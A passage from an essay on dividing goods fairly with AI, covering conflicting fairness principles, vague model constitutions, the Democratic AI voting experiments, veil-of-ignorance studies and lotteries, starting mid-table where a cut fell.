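| What if nobody knows whether A had a faster machine? | Go by output: A $8, B $4 | Assume equal effort: $6 each |

In the second row, A gets w × 8 + (1 − w) × 3 dollars, where w is the weight on output. Any w from 0 to 1 treats like cases alike, so the principle allows A any amount from 3 to 8 dollars.

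*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) finds the same gap in tests of whether algorithms are fair. One test checks whether an algorithm treats similar people similarly, but deciding who counts as similar already requires a value judgement.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel suspects that the word "fairness" often stands in for different ideas. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed on what these meant and how to apply them. For example, some people want only unbiased procedures, while others also care about who ends up better off.

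The principles that developers write for their models have similar gaps. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined "constitutions", lists of principles for training models, and found many too vague to follow. In an exercise that collected proposed principles, one proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that it should not be trained on diversity, equity and inclusion. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that a common shorter standard, that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. For example, helping A get 8 dollars means not helping B buy the medicine.

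When a list of principles doesn't specify how much each one counts, the people who label training data often decide this in practice. They compare two answers using the list and choose the better one. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, describes evidence that in a large portion of such comparisons the principles conflict or none of them settles the choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) found that different annotators ranked the principles differently. A model trained on these choices can therefore learn priorities that nobody wrote down.

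### What the agreement still rules out

Agreeing on the principle does rule out some divisions. A can't take all 12 dollars for no reason. If A and B had produced the same amount and had the same needs, anyone who wanted an 8–4 split would have to point to some other difference between them.

The principle also requires consistency. An AI that gives A 8 dollars for making 8 units must give B 8 dollars for making 8 units, and developers can test this by swapping the names. A claimant can't ask for a split by output after a good day and an equal split after a bad one, as some of the anonymous partners in Los Angeles and Osaka may have done.

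People who accept only output, need and equality as reasons can reject a 10–2 split, because no mixture of the three gives A more than 8 dollars. But others also accept reasons that many Norwegians would reject, such as winning a lottery.

### Copying what people already do

Gabriel argues that AI designers should look for a fair way to choose principles, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even if they found that theory, people with reasonable but conflicting values would still disagree with it. One candidate is to use whatever rule people already apply in each setting, such as merit for promotions, need for medicine and equal shares among friends.

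This would handle many everyday cases well. It works less well where people in the same setting disagree, as they do over ventilators, or where settings overlap, as when two friends start a business. What people do is also not always what they ought to do. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, criticise researchers who treat a model's agreement with most people as a sign that its moral judgements are sound.

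An AI that adapted to local norms would respect the differences between societies, but Gabriel sees three limits. Some local practices are oppressive, societies that each follow their own norms can conflict, and an AI used worldwide may be hard to split into national versions. If A lives in Oslo and B in Shanghai, no single local norm covers the money they earn together. Even within Shanghai, following the majority view of luck would override many residents who disagree.

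In a village where custom gives women less food than men, an AI that copied local norms would do the same. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, looked for conflicts with human rights in how GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen answered questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. Three models then judged whether the answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or charters from Asia, the Arab region and Africa.

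BLOOM and Qwen gave answers that were less like those of people in WEIRD countries, and 2 to 4 per cent more likely to violate human rights, especially on gender and equality. Some models agreed that a husband should always know where his wife is. The study is more useful as an example of the conflict than as a measure of it, because the difference is small, the five models are older, and their developers trained them differently. It also didn't test how the models would divide anything.

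Human rights could limit which local norms an AI follows. Gabriel points out that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for human rights. Rights not to suffer harm have the widest support but don't settle most questions of division. Rights to goods such as food and health care have less support in practice. They give more guidance, but even a right to health care doesn't determine which of two patients gets the only ventilator.

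### Letting the people affected vote

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI to design a sharing rule that people would vote for. In each round of their game, four players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. One player always received 10 coins, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a rule determined how much each player got back.

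The AI's rule competed against three others. If the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the three poorer players each contribute both of their coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Shares depend on | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

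The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules both apply equity, but they count different things as a contribution.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. The AI then learned by trial and error which rule won the most votes from these simulated players. New players tried two rules and voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. The AI's rule was similar to the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who contributed less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. Under the most unequal conditions, when the poorer players had only 2 or 4 coins each, it won 47 per cent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from an even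 split.

Koster's team also trained a rule on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. This rule paid mainly the three poorer players, so the richer one stopped contributing and the group earned less. It won only 43 per cent of votes against the AI's original rule, so the players weren't simply voting to take money from the rich.

Still, the votes don't show what people thought was fair, because players were choosing a rule under which they would earn money. The participants also came only from the United Kingdom and the United States. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting can benefit most people at a minority's expense, and say that they are not proposing government by AI.

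Voting may not produce a stable answer. Suppose C joins A and B, and each votes for whichever division pays them more. A and B can outvote C and take 6 dollars each. A and C can then outvote B, with 8 dollars for A and 4 for C. B and C can then outvote A, with 5 for B and 7 for C. But A and B both prefer the first split, so the voting goes round in a circle. If A and B bargain instead, the result depends on who can wait longer, which puts B at a disadvantage because B needs the medicine.

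*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work, including a newer method in which researchers start with a random rule and improve it over about seven rounds of human votes, so they don't need to invent rival rules for it to beat. The resulting rule was still more popular than strong rules that people had designed. But participants who know that their votes will train a system could vote strategically, and voting leaves out the discussion in which people might change their minds. Researchers also still choose whom to ask, so they decide who belongs to the group before anyone votes.

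### Choosing without knowing one's own position

People behind a veil of ignorance can't choose rules to their own advantage. Gabriel suggested in 2020 that people who chose rules for AI this way might favour the worst off. He, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in five studies with about 2,500 UK residents, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023).

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, in fields where trees were plentiful or sparse. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help those with the best fields, which would collect the most trees, or those with the worst. Only some participants knew which field they had.

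In four of the five studies, people behind the veil chose to help the worst off more often than people who knew their position. In a study of 890 people, the odds that they did so were 2.6 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 72 per cent. The researchers then asked participants what they would choose for another round with a new field. Some who had chosen to help the worst off would now lose by that choice. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position from the start.

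The wording of the options mattered. When the researchers called them "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results, they found no reliable effect of the veil.

The principle people choose also depends on the options they are given. Weidinger's participants could choose only between helping the worst off and getting the greatest total. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students had four principles to choose from and mostly preferred an income floor. In Weidinger's studies, chance decided who got the good fields, so they are a poor guide to what A deserves for making more units. A could object that the veil hides the fact that supports A's claim.

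An AI could also reason impartially on people's behalf. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that impartial deliberation could help identify principles and guide an AI's moral reasoning. Deck and colleagues show a risk in leaving this to AI alone. They repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of language-model agents, and 29 of 33 groups chose the income floor, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. The choices differed between Chinese and American models, and agents working in Spanish kept more varied views than those working in English or Mandarin. A panel of such agents would understate how much people disagree, and the choice of model would partly determine the result. The agents may also have learned about the original experiment from their training text.

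### Floors, lotteries and stated rules

Another proposal is to guarantee each claimant enough to live on and let them choose how to divide the rest. The floor has fairly broad support, from the student groups behind the veil to the Maasai custom of giving to those in need. But it settles a smaller part of the division when there is more to share. With 12 dollars, paying for B's medicine leaves only 3 to divide. With 60 dollars, 51 remain, and A gets 34 dollars if they divide by output but 25.50 if they divide equally. A floor also fails when there is too little to meet everyone's needs.

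A ventilator can't be divided between patients, but a lottery can give each of them a chance of getting it. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* builds on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for putting randomness into automated decisions. If one patient's claim were twice as strong as the other's, a weighted lottery would give the first patient a two-thirds chance. Randomness may matter more for software than for a single doctor, because a program that many hospitals use, and that always decides a close call the same way, would turn away the same kind of patient every time. But someone still has to decide how strong each claim is, and lotteries are unpopular in medicine.

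The simplest proposal is for the responsible institution to state the rule. A hospital might write "best chance of survival first, then waiting time", which patients can read and challenge. Cookson and colleagues found that some models also followed a mathematical objective better than an instruction to be fair. But an employer's stated rule can be unjust, so laws and rights must still limit such rules. Razeghi doubts that any list of rules can cover every case, and recommends recording the reasons for each decision, as judges do, so that others can review them.

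Often no institution is involved, for example when two sisters ask a chatbot how to divide their late mother's furniture. The chatbot can ask them which considerations matter, or show them how each rule would divide the furniture and let them choose. The rules it listed and the words it used to describe them would still influence their decision.
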